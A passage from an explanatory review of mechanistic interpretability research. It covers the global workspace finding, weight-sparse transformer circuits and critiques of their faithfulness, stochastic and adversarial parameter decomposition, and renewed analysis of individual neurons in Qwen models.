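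The questions about capitals are easy in another respect, since the researchers knew the intermediate step in advance. On arithmetic prompts, Patel and colleagues found the labels too coarse to show known structure, such as the difference between a lookup feature and a feature for the sum. They also tried the method on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. An automatic filter selected ten graphs for people to review, and two of these were interesting. The method can help researchers decide where to look, but its labels still need testing.

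### The global workspace as a higher-level description

Attribution graphs start from small units and combine them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) starts with a larger division, between concepts that the model is ready to put into words and the rest of its processing. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that only a small part of the brain's activity is available for speech and deliberate reasoning, while most processing stays automatic.

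The researchers developed the Jacobian lens to find the corresponding part of a language model. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives that shows how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. As MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains, the lens measures the effect of the model's activations on its eventual outputs, averaged over many contexts. Gurnee and colleagues call the representations it identifies the J-space. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, describes the J-space as lying within a band of intermediate layers.

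The J-space carries intermediate results that the model can use in different ways. In Anthropic's example, once the concept "France" is active there, the model can use it to find the country's capital, currency or continent. This is the same kind of intermediate step as "Texas" in the question about Dallas, but describing such a step takes a group of features in the attribution graph and only one concept in the J-space. At the algorithmic level of description, these concepts are candidates for the algorithm's variables.

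The J-space leaves out most of the forward pass. Anthropic reports that it is not involved in fluent speech, correct grammar or the recall of simple facts, and that its patterns are smaller in magnitude than other representations. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, the model still held normal conversations but lost what Anthropic calls higher-order cognitive functions. Even a full account of the J-space would therefore not explain how the model produces an ordinary grammatical sentence.

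## Weight-sparse transformers: training a network to have small circuits

An attribution graph describes a substitute for the model's MLPs, and the substitute may work differently from the original. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a language model whose own neurons and weights are easy to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this by forcing almost all of a transformer's weights to be zero. Their models are small and trained only on Python code, but the researchers traced the computation behind a few simple behaviours down to single weights.

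### Training with almost all weights at zero

In an ordinary (dense) transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to every channel of the residual stream (a channel is one number in the stream's vector). Gao and colleagues kept a design close to GPT-2 but changed the training. After each weight update, they keep only the entries with the largest absolute values in every matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they keep shrinks over the first half of training until, in the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains. They can then make a model much wider without adding connections.

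The constraint is meant to discourage superposition, because a neuron with only a few connections can't spread a concept over many channels. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao adds that it is a straightforward way to rule out interference, the large but meaningless weights that made the transcoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku hard to read. The models also have one dense part, a table that scores each possible next token from the current token alone, so the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens often follow each other.

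### Finding the smallest circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of Python code. In one, the model should follow a variable name with `.add` if an earlier line defined the variable as a set, or with `+=` if that line defined it as a string.

For each task, a pruning algorithm searches for the smallest set of nodes that can perform it. A node is a neuron, one channel of an attention head's query, key or value vector, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a single nonzero weight between two nodes. These units are far smaller than those of the indirect object circuit, which are whole attention heads.

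The algorithm gives each node a number, keeps the node if the number is positive, and otherwise fixes its activation at the average over the training data. It then adjusts these numbers to minimize

task loss + c × (number of nodes kept)

where c sets how much each extra node costs. Finally, it changes the number of nodes until the circuit's loss on the task is 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right continuation. Averaging over all the training data makes this a harder test than the template averages that Wang and colleagues used.

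### How the model closes a string

A Python string that opens with a single quotation mark must also close with one, and the same goes for double quotation marks. In this task, the opening parenthesis and quotation mark form one token, `('` or `("`, and the closing pair is `')` or `")`. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works as follows:

1. The embedding represents `('` in one residual channel and `("` in another.
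2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read these channels. Neuron 985 is positive for both tokens, so it detects any opening quotation mark. Neuron 460 is positive for `("` and negative for `('`, so it distinguishes the two types. Each neuron writes its result to a residual channel.
3. Head 82 in layer 10 uses the detector as its key (channel 1 of the head) and the type as its value (channel 0). At the last token, the query has a constant positive value. The attention score is the query times the key, so the head attends to the opening quotation mark and ignores the text in between.
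4. The head copies the type to the last token and writes it to residual channel 83. A positive value there favours `")`, and a negative value favours `')`.

The nine edges match this description if we count four weights into the two neurons, one out of each neuron, one into the key, one into the value and one from the value to channel 83. At the algorithm level, the model finds the opening quotation mark, stores its type and outputs the same type.

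Gao and colleagues checked that the query is constant. Fixing it at one value on all the training data raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 for setting it to zero. They also looked at what the nodes do outside the task, and found that throughout the training data channel 83 is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. But they picked this node as a good example, and not every node in the circuit has such a clear meaning on ordinary code.

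### Predicting mistakes from the bracket circuit

In another task, a different sparse model must decide whether to end a list with one closing bracket, for a flat list, or two, for a list inside another list. Each opening bracket activates three residual channels (759, 826 and 1711), and a value channel of head 125 in layer 2 adds them up. This head attends equally to all tokens, so it writes the average of the bracket signal over the text so far to channel 1249. Head 80 in layer 4 turns the average into a yes-or-no answer. This head has a fixed alternative target for its attention, called an attention sink, and attends to the text only if the average is high enough to outweigh the sink. It then signals a double bracket through channel 1079.

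If each opening bracket counts as 1 and other tokens as 0, the quantity in channel 1249 is

depth signal = opening brackets so far / tokens so far

The formula predicts two kinds of mistake. Unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list should raise the signal and make a flat list look nested. A very long list should lower the signal and make a nested list look flat, because the signal, unlike a real count of nesting depth, depends on the length of the text. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 of a flat list with 10 tokens.

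Both predictions were correct. With a suitable comment, the model closed a flat list with two brackets, and on long nested lists it used only one. The long-list test used the full model rather than the pruned circuit, and the mistakes varied with the strength of channel 1249. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The long-list result is stronger evidence than the sentences with two repeated names that Wang and colleagues used, because there seems to be little reason to expect length to matter unless one knows that the model takes an average.

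The bracket circuit is less complete than the one for quotation marks. Gao and colleagues manually removed some parts that seemed redundant, such as attention layer 3, which largely repeats the work of layer 2. They then scaled up other parts to compensate. They warn that such rescaling can hide superposition, although their checks suggested that it was harmless here. The table compares the three circuits they analysed by hand, each of which took a researcher about a day.

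| Circuit | Main parts | Edges from these parts to the whole network | Could someone trace it without examples of the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons, 1 query-key channel, 1 value channel | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 | Probably |
| Counting brackets | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 for the parts left out | Probably not |
| Type of a variable | 4 query-key channels, 3 value channels | 100 | Perhaps not |

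In the third circuit, one head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it as a set or a string. A later head uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type. Gao and colleagues describe this circuit in less detail and call it only partly interpretable.

### Circuit size, capability and cost

On average across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. The researchers tested whether the circuits were sufficient by ablating everything else, which pruning already requires. They tested whether the circuits were necessary by ablating only the circuits' nodes, and this severely damaged performance on the tasks.

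With a fixed total number of weights, making more of them zero shrinks the circuits but makes the model worse at predicting code. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts code better. However, Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists this as an unsolved problem.

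The other obstacle is that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't fit into blocks. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second in the units built for multiplying blocks, but only about 60 trillion in its other units. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones, so they rule out training a frontier model this way.

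### Bridges to a dense model

Sparse models are too inefficient to deploy, so Gao and colleagues also tried to use one to explain an existing dense model. They trained the sparse model together with bridges, which translate between the two models' activations before every attention layer and every MLP. Each bridge has an encoder that maps the dense model's activations to the sparse model's, and a decoder that does the reverse.

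Besides the usual code prediction, training pushes the translated activations to be close to the real ones. It also uses mixed forward passes, in which one model runs up to some layer, a bridge translates its activations, and the other model finishes the run. Training pushes the final prediction of each mixed pass towards the one the dense model would have made alone. Each mixed pass switches models only once, because the number of ways to combine the two models doubles with every layer.

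The researchers tested the bridges on two tasks with four-layer models. In the first, they gave the dense model a string with a double quotation mark, calculated how the sparse model's type channel would change if the mark were single, and added the translated change to the dense model's activations. The probability of a single quotation mark rose steeply. In the second task, a line that starts with `while True` should end in a colon, but one that starts with `return True` should not. Changing the corresponding channel made a colon more likely after `return True`, but the effect was weaker.

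These tests show that a readable channel in the sparse model can correspond to a direction the dense model uses, but not that the dense model computes the quotation type with the same neurons and edges, or even in the same steps. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary and suggest training bridged models on a narrow but important kind of text, such as cases of deception or refusal, which would take less work than explaining everything a frontier model does.

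### Whether pruning finds the model's own circuit

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the method on two-layer models trained on simple stories. The main result mostly held. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three language tasks, and only some did on the third. But several experiments suggested that pruning can produce a circuit that the full model doesn't use.

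In one task, the model had to continue phrases such as "when rita went to the woods," with "she", or with "he" for a male name. Drori replaced the right answers with nonsense, making the target "when" for female names and "is" for male names. Pruning still found a circuit that gave these answers more than 95% of the time, using about 30 nodes compared with about 10 for the sensible task. In the sensible task's circuit, one attention head attended to all words equally, although it focused on the name in the full model. It still worked because its remaining value channels were active only on names. Some nodes also changed their meaning. For example, one was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the circuit.

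The most direct test used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori pruned only on sentences in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could predict the pronoun either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. On sentences with two people of the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the required loss, but many of these produced a circuit that followed the second rule and failed on the same-gender sentences.

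Gao and colleagues had already argued that averages from the training data were unlikely to make circuits look better than they are, because unusual activations should do more harm than good. That may be true of random ablations, but pruning searches for the set of ablations that gives the lowest loss. A commenter who had seen similar effects with another method explained that the search can give misleading results by removing important nodes whose effects cancel in a way that keeps the loss low. The commenter suggested letting an adversary choose which nodes outside the circuit to ablate, so that the circuit has to work in the worst case.

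The criticism applies less directly to the original circuits, because Drori replaced pruned activations with zero instead of their averages. This gave smaller circuits, though another commenter reported usually finding the opposite. Drori acknowledges that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, though the pronoun task would have needed about 100 nodes, and says that the results are about pruning and not sparse training itself. Activations on ordinary code and mistakes in the full model also support the quotation mark and bracket circuits, and this evidence doesn't depend on pruning. The figure of 16 times smaller has no such support, and Drori recommends measuring it again with a pruning method that passes a faithfulness test.

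Gao and colleagues say that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test. This test requires that nodes outside the circuit can take any value they have on the training data, and that two values with the same interpretation can replace each other. The second condition often fails because an activation's strength carries information beyond whether it is on.

### Weights outside the chosen tasks

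Even perfect circuits for all 20 tasks would explain only a little of what the models do. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of their computation remain uninterpreted. In a comment on leogao's announcement of the work, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would extend to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. The paper doesn't have a solution. It predicts that circuits for complex behaviour will be extremely large, and says that people may need automated tools to understand them and that some behaviour may have no simple description.

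Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, measured coverage without choosing tasks first. They set single nonzero MLP weights to zero, one at a time, and recorded the positions in a large body of text where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote short programs to describe those positions. To score a description, they switched the weight back on only at the positions the program picked out, and then only at all other positions. If the first restored 80% of the lost performance and the second 10%, the score would be 0.8, the lower of 80% and 100% − 10%. A weight passed if its score was at least 0.75 and the description applied to no more than half of all positions.

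| Model | Weights that passed on new text | Weights that passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model had no reliable short description. Among the weights with the largest effects, about a quarter had one. The test is also fairly lenient, since it covers only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation.

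Limiting the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights may require a smaller increase in model size. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each MLP but only the eight strongest active at a time. When they cut the active neurons from 64 to eight, the MLP had to be only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss. They also looked for small sets of neurons that could reproduce single predictions. For 14 of 15 prompts, at most 50 neurons were enough to preserve 95% of the predicted token's probability, and the median was 12. Each of these circuits applies to only one prompt and doesn't explain the attention heads.

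Because this model's neurons are known and mostly readable, Korznikov and colleagues could also check how well other methods recover them. They trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on one MLP layer and compared the learned features with the vectors that the real neurons write to the residual stream. The average cosine similarity to the closest feature was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the autoencoder. Even the transcoder recovered the neurons only approximately, although it had as many features as the layer had neurons.

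## Parameter decomposition: splitting the weights instead of the activations

Transcoders and sparse autoencoders learn their features from a model's activations, so the features don't show which of the model's weights do the computing. Both methods also leave a reconstruction error. Parameter decomposition instead splits the weights into components that add up to the original weights, in the hope that each component carries out one piece of the computation. Adding up any subset of these components gives weights that fit the same architecture, whereas a transcoder is a different network.

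*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps: breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. Parameter decomposition is a method for the first step.

### What makes a good component

Braun and colleagues published the first such method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in January 2025. It makes three demands:

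- The components add up to the weights of the original network.
- The network needs as few of them as possible for any one input.
- Each component is as simple as possible, which means that it involves few layers and has low rank.

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it can write to. A rank-one matrix is the product U Vᵀ of two vectors. It measures how much of the direction V its input contains and writes a proportional amount in the direction U.

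The first demand barely restricts the decomposition, because there are endless ways to write a matrix as a sum. Most of the restriction comes from the second, which is based on the assumption that a network uses different parts of itself for different inputs.

According to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output on a given input. It then runs the network again with only the k components with the highest estimates. Training adjusts the components until the second output matches the first, while pushing them to have low rank and add up to the original weights.

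This method worked on toy models, but every component takes as much memory as the whole network. The researcher also has to choose k in advance, usually without knowing how many components an input needs. And gradients can give inaccurate estimates of the contributions, so that training adjusts the wrong components.

### Testing components by random ablation

Bushnaq and colleagues designed stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) to solve these problems. It splits each weight matrix W into rank-one components:

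W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

A 768 by 3,072 matrix has about 2.4 million entries, but a rank-one component can be described with only 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers. The number of components can exceed the matrix's rank, so the method can separate features in superposition. A mechanism that has a higher rank or involves several matrices should appear as a group of components that the network needs on the same inputs.

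For each component and input, a small trained network predicts the causal importance g_c(x), a number between 0 and 1. At 0, a researcher should be able to remove the component completely, partly or not at all without changing the output. At 1, the component has to stay. At 0.95, it should be possible to shrink it by up to 5%. To check these predictions, SPD multiplies every component by a random mask:

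m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c, with r_c drawn at random between 0 and 1

If W′ is the sum of the masked components, f the network and D a measure of the difference between two outputs, training minimizes

L = L_sum + β₁ L_all + β₂ L_layer + β₃ L_few

| Term | Formula | What it penalizes |
|---|---|---|
| L_sum | (1/N) Σ (W − Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ)² | Components that don't add up to the N original weights |
| L_all | D(f(x; W′), f(x; W)) | A different output when all matrices have masks |
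| L_layer | The same, averaged over runs with a mask on only one matrix | A different output when one matrix has a mask |
| L_few | Σ_c g_c(x)^p | Components with high causal importance |

No term for simplicity is necessary, because the components already have rank one and lie in a single matrix.

The random masks matter because components can cancel each other out. If two components push the output equally far in opposite directions, removing both leaves it unchanged, so a method that always removes all "unimportant" components together could wrongly count both as unimportant. A random mask will usually weaken one more than the other, which changes the output and exposes the mistake.

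### Five features in two dimensions

The toy model of superposition, which Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a good test because the right components are known. It takes in a few numbers, most of them zero, compresses them into a smaller hidden layer and tries to rebuild them:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

With five inputs and two hidden values, the columns of the trained W point to the corners of a regular pentagon. If they have length 1, they are (1, 0), (0.31, 0.95), (−0.81, 0.59), (−0.81, −0.59) and (0.31, −0.95).

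W can be split into its two rows or its five columns, and either set adds up to W exactly. Most inputs need both rows. With columns, an input with one nonzero number needs only one component. For the input (0, 0.8, 0, 0, 0), the second column produces the hidden values (0.25, 0.76). The other four columns multiply zeros, so removing them makes no difference. When the outputs are computed, the hidden values partly overlap with the other four directions, which gives 0.25 for two outputs and −0.65 for the other two. The negative offset b and ReLU turn all four into zero, so the other columns are unnecessary here as well.

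Bushnaq and colleagues gave SPD 20 components. It recovered the five columns and left the other 15 components close to zero. It also recovered all the columns of a model with 40 inputs and ten hidden values. In both models the components pointed in almost exactly the right directions, and their average length was within about 1% of the correct value. APD's components were about 10% too short.

In a second test, they inserted an identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, between the two steps. A transcoder can keep dividing a step like this into more and more specific features. APD failed on this model, but SPD used exactly two components for the inserted matrix, the fewest rank-one matrices that can add up to a two-by-two identity matrix. Many other pairs also add up to the identity, so the two components are meaningful only as a group.

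### Larger toy models and small transformers

Another toy network computes x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs, although it has only 50 neurons. SPD split the neurons' input matrix into 100 components, one per input, each connected to many neurons. It split their output matrix into 50 components that act together on nearly every input, so they form a single mechanism. APD had split the output matrix into 100 components, roughly one per input.

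APD and SPD disagreed here, and there was no known solution to show which was right. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD was wrong because k was badly chosen, but they had originally been unsure which answer to expect. This uncertainty makes the case more like a real network than the other tests are. SPD gave similar results when the neurons were spread over two or three layers, although these results depended on the random starting point.

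The first uses of parameter decomposition on transformers were limited. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) cite work by other researchers that used the approach to find induction heads in a transformer trained on an artificial task and applied SPD to a single layer of GPT-2 small. They point out that no earlier application had tested the components against ablations chosen to do the most damage.

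### A four-layer language model

The 2026 team, half of whom work at the interpretability company Goodfire, found that random masks were too weak a test for language models. They measure average behaviour, but some of the huge number of possible masks made the model do worse than random guessing. The team's method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore adds an adversary, an optimizer that searches for the most harmful masks on the supposedly unimportant components. Training then makes the decomposition more robust against those masks. A commenter on Drori's study of pruned circuits had suggested the same kind of worst-case test.

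VPD also adds a term for simplicity, because Bushnaq and colleagues noticed that a rank-one component can combine two unrelated mechanisms that the model uses on different inputs. Up to a constant factor, the new term is

L_freq = Σ_c n_c log₂(1 + n_c)

where n_c adds up the causal importance of component c (raised to the power p) over all positions in a batch of text. A component that is fully important at eight positions costs 8 × log₂ 9 ≈ 25.4. Two components that are important at four positions each cost 2 × 4 × log₂ 5 ≈ 18.6, so training favours splitting the first one up.

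The model has four layers and 67 million weights, and was trained on ordinary text. The researchers decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices but not the token embeddings, which contain more than half of the weights. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available components ended up in use, and an average of 205 are needed at each position in a text. The table shows how well the model predicts text when it runs on the components.

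| Components in the model | Loss | Share of the original training needed for this loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All, with random masks on the less important ones | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with causal importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with causal importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

These small differences in loss can represent much of a model's training, because loss falls slowly late in training. With only its active components, the model performs about as well as it did after an eighth of its training. OpenAI's autoencoder for GPT-4 did about as well by this measure while replacing the activations of only one layer, although Bushnaq and colleagues warn that the measure may not be comparable between models.

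They also compared VPD with transcoders on the model's MLP layers. VPD reproduced the model's predictions better with the same number of active parts. However, VPD is trained to match the final output, while transcoders are normally trained to match each layer's activations. When both were trained for the same goals, VPD no longer had a clear lead, although the transcoders did worse on goals they had not been trained for.

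A clearer advantage is that VPD's components don't keep splitting as more become available. VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 components when the number available ranged from half to four times the original. The number of active transcoder features grew almost in proportion to the number available.

### Attention that spans several heads

The attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku took attention patterns as given, and the analysis of the indirect object circuit treated each head as a single unit. VPD's components can span all the heads in a layer, so VPD revealed attention behaviour that no single head carries out.

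Splitting the query and key matrices into components turns a head's score for an earlier position into a sum over pairs:

score = Σ (x_now · V_Q,c) (U_Q,c · U_K,d) (V_K,d · x_earlier), over all query components c and key components d

The first factor measures how strongly the current position activates the query component, and the last measures how strongly the earlier position activates the key component. The middle factor measures how well the two components match in a particular head. In the actual model, this factor also depends on the distance between the positions.

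Bushnaq and colleagues traced previous-token attention in the model's second layer to one pair of components that are active on nearly all tokens and affect several heads. A researcher who studies heads would instead call one head the previous-token head, because it gives about 60% of its attention to that token. Ablating the pair's query component sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had previously attended to them, while ablating any other query component had no distinguishable effect.

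The same query component also pairs with a key component for punctuation, brackets and line breaks, which directs attention to boundaries further back in the text. Another query component is active on verbs such as "is" and "seems" and pairs with key components for "it" and "there" to detect phrases such as "it is" and "there is". This detector sometimes connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Anthropic's attributions for attention had divided scores among pairs of features but, according to Bushnaq and colleagues, did not identify units that span several heads.

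### Whether a complete sum gives a complete explanation

VPD's components add up to the decomposed matrices exactly, because the researchers define one more component for each matrix as whatever is left over:

Δ = W − Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

The sum would therefore be exact even if the other components were meaningless. Similarly, the local replacement models for Claude 3.5 Haiku matched the original only because the researchers had added the transcoder's errors back. There is more reason to call VPD complete, because it penalizes the size of Δ and requires the model to work without it. Leaving Δ out raises the loss only from 2.71 to 2.72.

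A decomposition can add up exactly to the original weights and still explain nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues describe one with a separate component for every text in the training data. Each component produces the right output for its own text and counts as unimportant for all others, and a last component makes up the difference from the original weights. This decomposition adds up exactly and needs only one component for any given text, but it is just a lookup table. Ablation tests rule it out, because partly switching on the components for other texts would ruin the output. The evidence for a decomposition therefore comes from the ablation tests, not from the sum.

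VPD's results on these tests are mixed. The researchers measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and would be less than 11 if the model gave every token the same probability. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 25.3 after 160. Removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant components therefore destroys the model's predictions.

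Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a decomposition should be robust to ablations someone might realistically perform, rather than to every possible mask. In superposition, inactive circuits add a little noise, which normally cancels out. An adversary could remove only the negative noise terms so that the rest no longer cancels, but no researcher would choose such a mask by accident. They acknowledge that they have no fully satisfying standard.

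How simple a circuit looks depends strongly on the standard used. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Pruning without an adversary finds six components that raise it to 0.895. They form two paths, one that carries the femaleness of "princess" to the next position and another that responds to the verb. But when the adversary chooses how to ablate the remaining components, the probability falls below 0.0005. A circuit pruned to withstand the adversary has 150 components and keeps the probability at 0.443. The six components are enough to produce "her", but they don't suppress other paths that would predict something else. The researchers described the main paths and did not try to understand the whole circuit.

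At the algorithm level, the explanation is even less complete. The researchers connected the components in attribution graphs, but nobody could calculate the model's output from such a graph alone. Although the components' weights add up to the model's weights, their effects don't add up in the same way, because there are non-linear steps between them. For example, if two components send 3 and −2 to a ReLU neuron, its output is 1, but separately they would produce 3 and 0. Describing each component by itself would therefore not explain what they do together, which is why Bushnaq and colleagues call their explanations incomplete.

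Researchers hope to combine explanations of single texts into explanations of whole tasks, and eventually of the whole model. For this to work, if one set of components explains the output on one text and a second set explains it on another, both sets together should still give the right output on both texts. It is unclear whether the current decomposition is robust enough for that.

### Cost, settings and uniqueness

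Rank-one components solved APD's memory problem, but VPD needs a separate eight-layer transformer to predict causal importance. Judging by its dimensions, this transformer has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. The explanation therefore depends on a larger network that nobody has explained, although the ablations do check its predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues still consider their language model small. They suggest that decomposing a model only for a chosen kind of text could take much less compute.

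The results can also depend on the settings. In the toy network with 50 neurons, a low β₃ gave several components for the same input, while a high β₃ split the output matrix into too many components. Bushnaq and colleagues replied that the results are far less sensitive to β₃ than to APD's k. They later found that most of the excess splitting disappeared when they stopped masks from falling slightly below zero. But VPD has added more settings, including the adversary's learning rate, which usually needs tuning for each model.

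The hardest objection to answer is that several decompositions may satisfy the same criteria. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that low rank and low frequency are only substitutes for computational simplicity, which nobody knows how to measure in general. They argue that their method lets the network's structure determine the components. The steady number of components partly supports this, but it doesn't show that the components are the same each time.

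Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, try to narrow the choice by decomposing weights and activations together. Their method ties each weight component to the activation features it reads or writes, and trains the components to reproduce what happens at the matrix under study. They applied it to Qwen-3-8B, more than 100 times the size of Goodfire's model, and report that it also recovers mechanisms behind the indirect object circuit. This makes the decomposition less arbitrary, but it depends on learned features again, so a missing or wrong feature could distort the components.

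## Neurons in Qwen models: whether the network's own units are enough

Researchers have to train transcoder features and parameter components, so an explanation built on them depends partly on how well that training went. An MLP's own neurons need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. Most researchers had stopped using neurons as units of analysis because many looked polysemantic, and the superposition hypothesis implied that studying them one at a time would not help. In October and November 2026, Goodfire published an essay and a companion study that challenge this view, based largely on evidence from the open Qwen language models. Goodfire's researchers claim that most neurons have one main function, or very few, which a short description can capture.

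### Circuits made of neurons

The research organisation Transluce had reopened the question in November 2025. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the earlier pessimism to studies that compared learned features with the entries of the vector an MLP adds to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons' activations, taken after each neuron's non-linear step, and their circuits became about 100 times smaller.

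They tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, for example whether the model continues "The parents" with "are" or "is". They scored every neuron's influence on the choice, kept the highest-scoring ones and replaced the others with their average activations. About 200 neurons reproduced almost all of the model's preference for the right verb, and ablating them removed almost all of it. Circuits made of autoencoder features were no smaller or more faithful.

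Arora and colleagues also repeated Anthropic's study of the question about Dallas. They found 257 neurons that strongly influenced the answer and picked out 23 by hand. These 23 fell into the same six groups that Anthropic had found using learned features in a different model. When they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model named capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron changed the answer from the capital to the state.

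These circuits have two weaknesses. The scoring method takes the attention patterns as given, as Anthropic's attribution graphs do, and the circuits are still too big for a person to read. When Arora and colleagues pruned connections as well as neurons in the agreement task, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness.

### The cat-and-car neuron reconsidered

Transluce showed that neurons can make small circuits, but it did not show that each neuron has a clear meaning. Nick Cammarata makes that larger claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which Goodfire published on 15 October 2026. Cammarata helped write *Zoom In*, the 2020 article that popularized the evidence he now disputes. He calls the essay informal and its argument a working hypothesis.

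His best-known example is the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with a car seen at an angle. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

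He also withdraws the example that first illustrated superposition, in which a car signal seemed to spread over dog neurons so that later layers could recover it. He now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit that would serve as an example. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes him as counting more than a hundred InceptionV1 neurons that detect a pose common to cars, dogs and other objects. An overlap between car and dog neurons would then be ordinary generalization.

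Cammarata proposes recursive generalization as an alternative to superposition for explaining polysemantic neurons. In this account, a neuron extends during training from its first job to related ones, and from those to others. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If this is right, a researcher can follow the connections between a neuron's jobs, whereas under superposition one job reveals almost nothing about the others.

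The different inputs a neuron responds to can have a connection that is hard to see. One neuron in a large language model responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali text and to web addresses in Base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. Decoding the addresses and translating the Bengali revealed more "pr" words. However, someone who looks hard enough can find something in common between almost any two things. Watching neurons develop their responses one after another during training gives stronger evidence. Cammarata says he has done this and found the same result everywhere he looked.

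He also retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, with newer design changes that help deep layers learn. He could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer, but he could interpret 99% to 100% of them in the new version. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also readable. A small network might have one neuron for all cars, while a larger one might have separate neurons for many kinds of car.

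This is good evidence that the messy last layer of InceptionV1 came from its design and not from a shortage of neurons. Superposition does happen, and the toy model with five features and two hidden values is a clear case of it. The disagreement is about how common it is in large trained networks.

### Gated neurons and their two poles

For language models, Cammarata's main figure comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. It counts poles instead of neurons, and the reason lies in how the neurons of most current language models work. They are gated, which means that each one compares its input x with two vectors:

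g = w_gate · x and u = w_up · x

a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

The neuron then multiplies a third vector, w_down, by its activation a and adds the result to the residual stream. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. With g = 3 and u = 2, the activation is 5.7, and with g = 3 and u = −2, it is −5.7. With g = −3 and u = 2, it is only −0.28. A gated neuron can therefore be strongly active with either a positive or a negative sign, and each sign is called a pole.

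Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, show why the poles need separate labels. When the activation is strong, it is approximately g × u, which can be rewritten as

g × u = ¼ (u + g)² − ¼ (u − g)²

The positive pole therefore responds to the sum of the vectors w_up and w_gate, and the negative pole to their difference. The sum and the difference are roughly at right angles, so the two poles may respond to quite different things. They also push the output in opposite directions.

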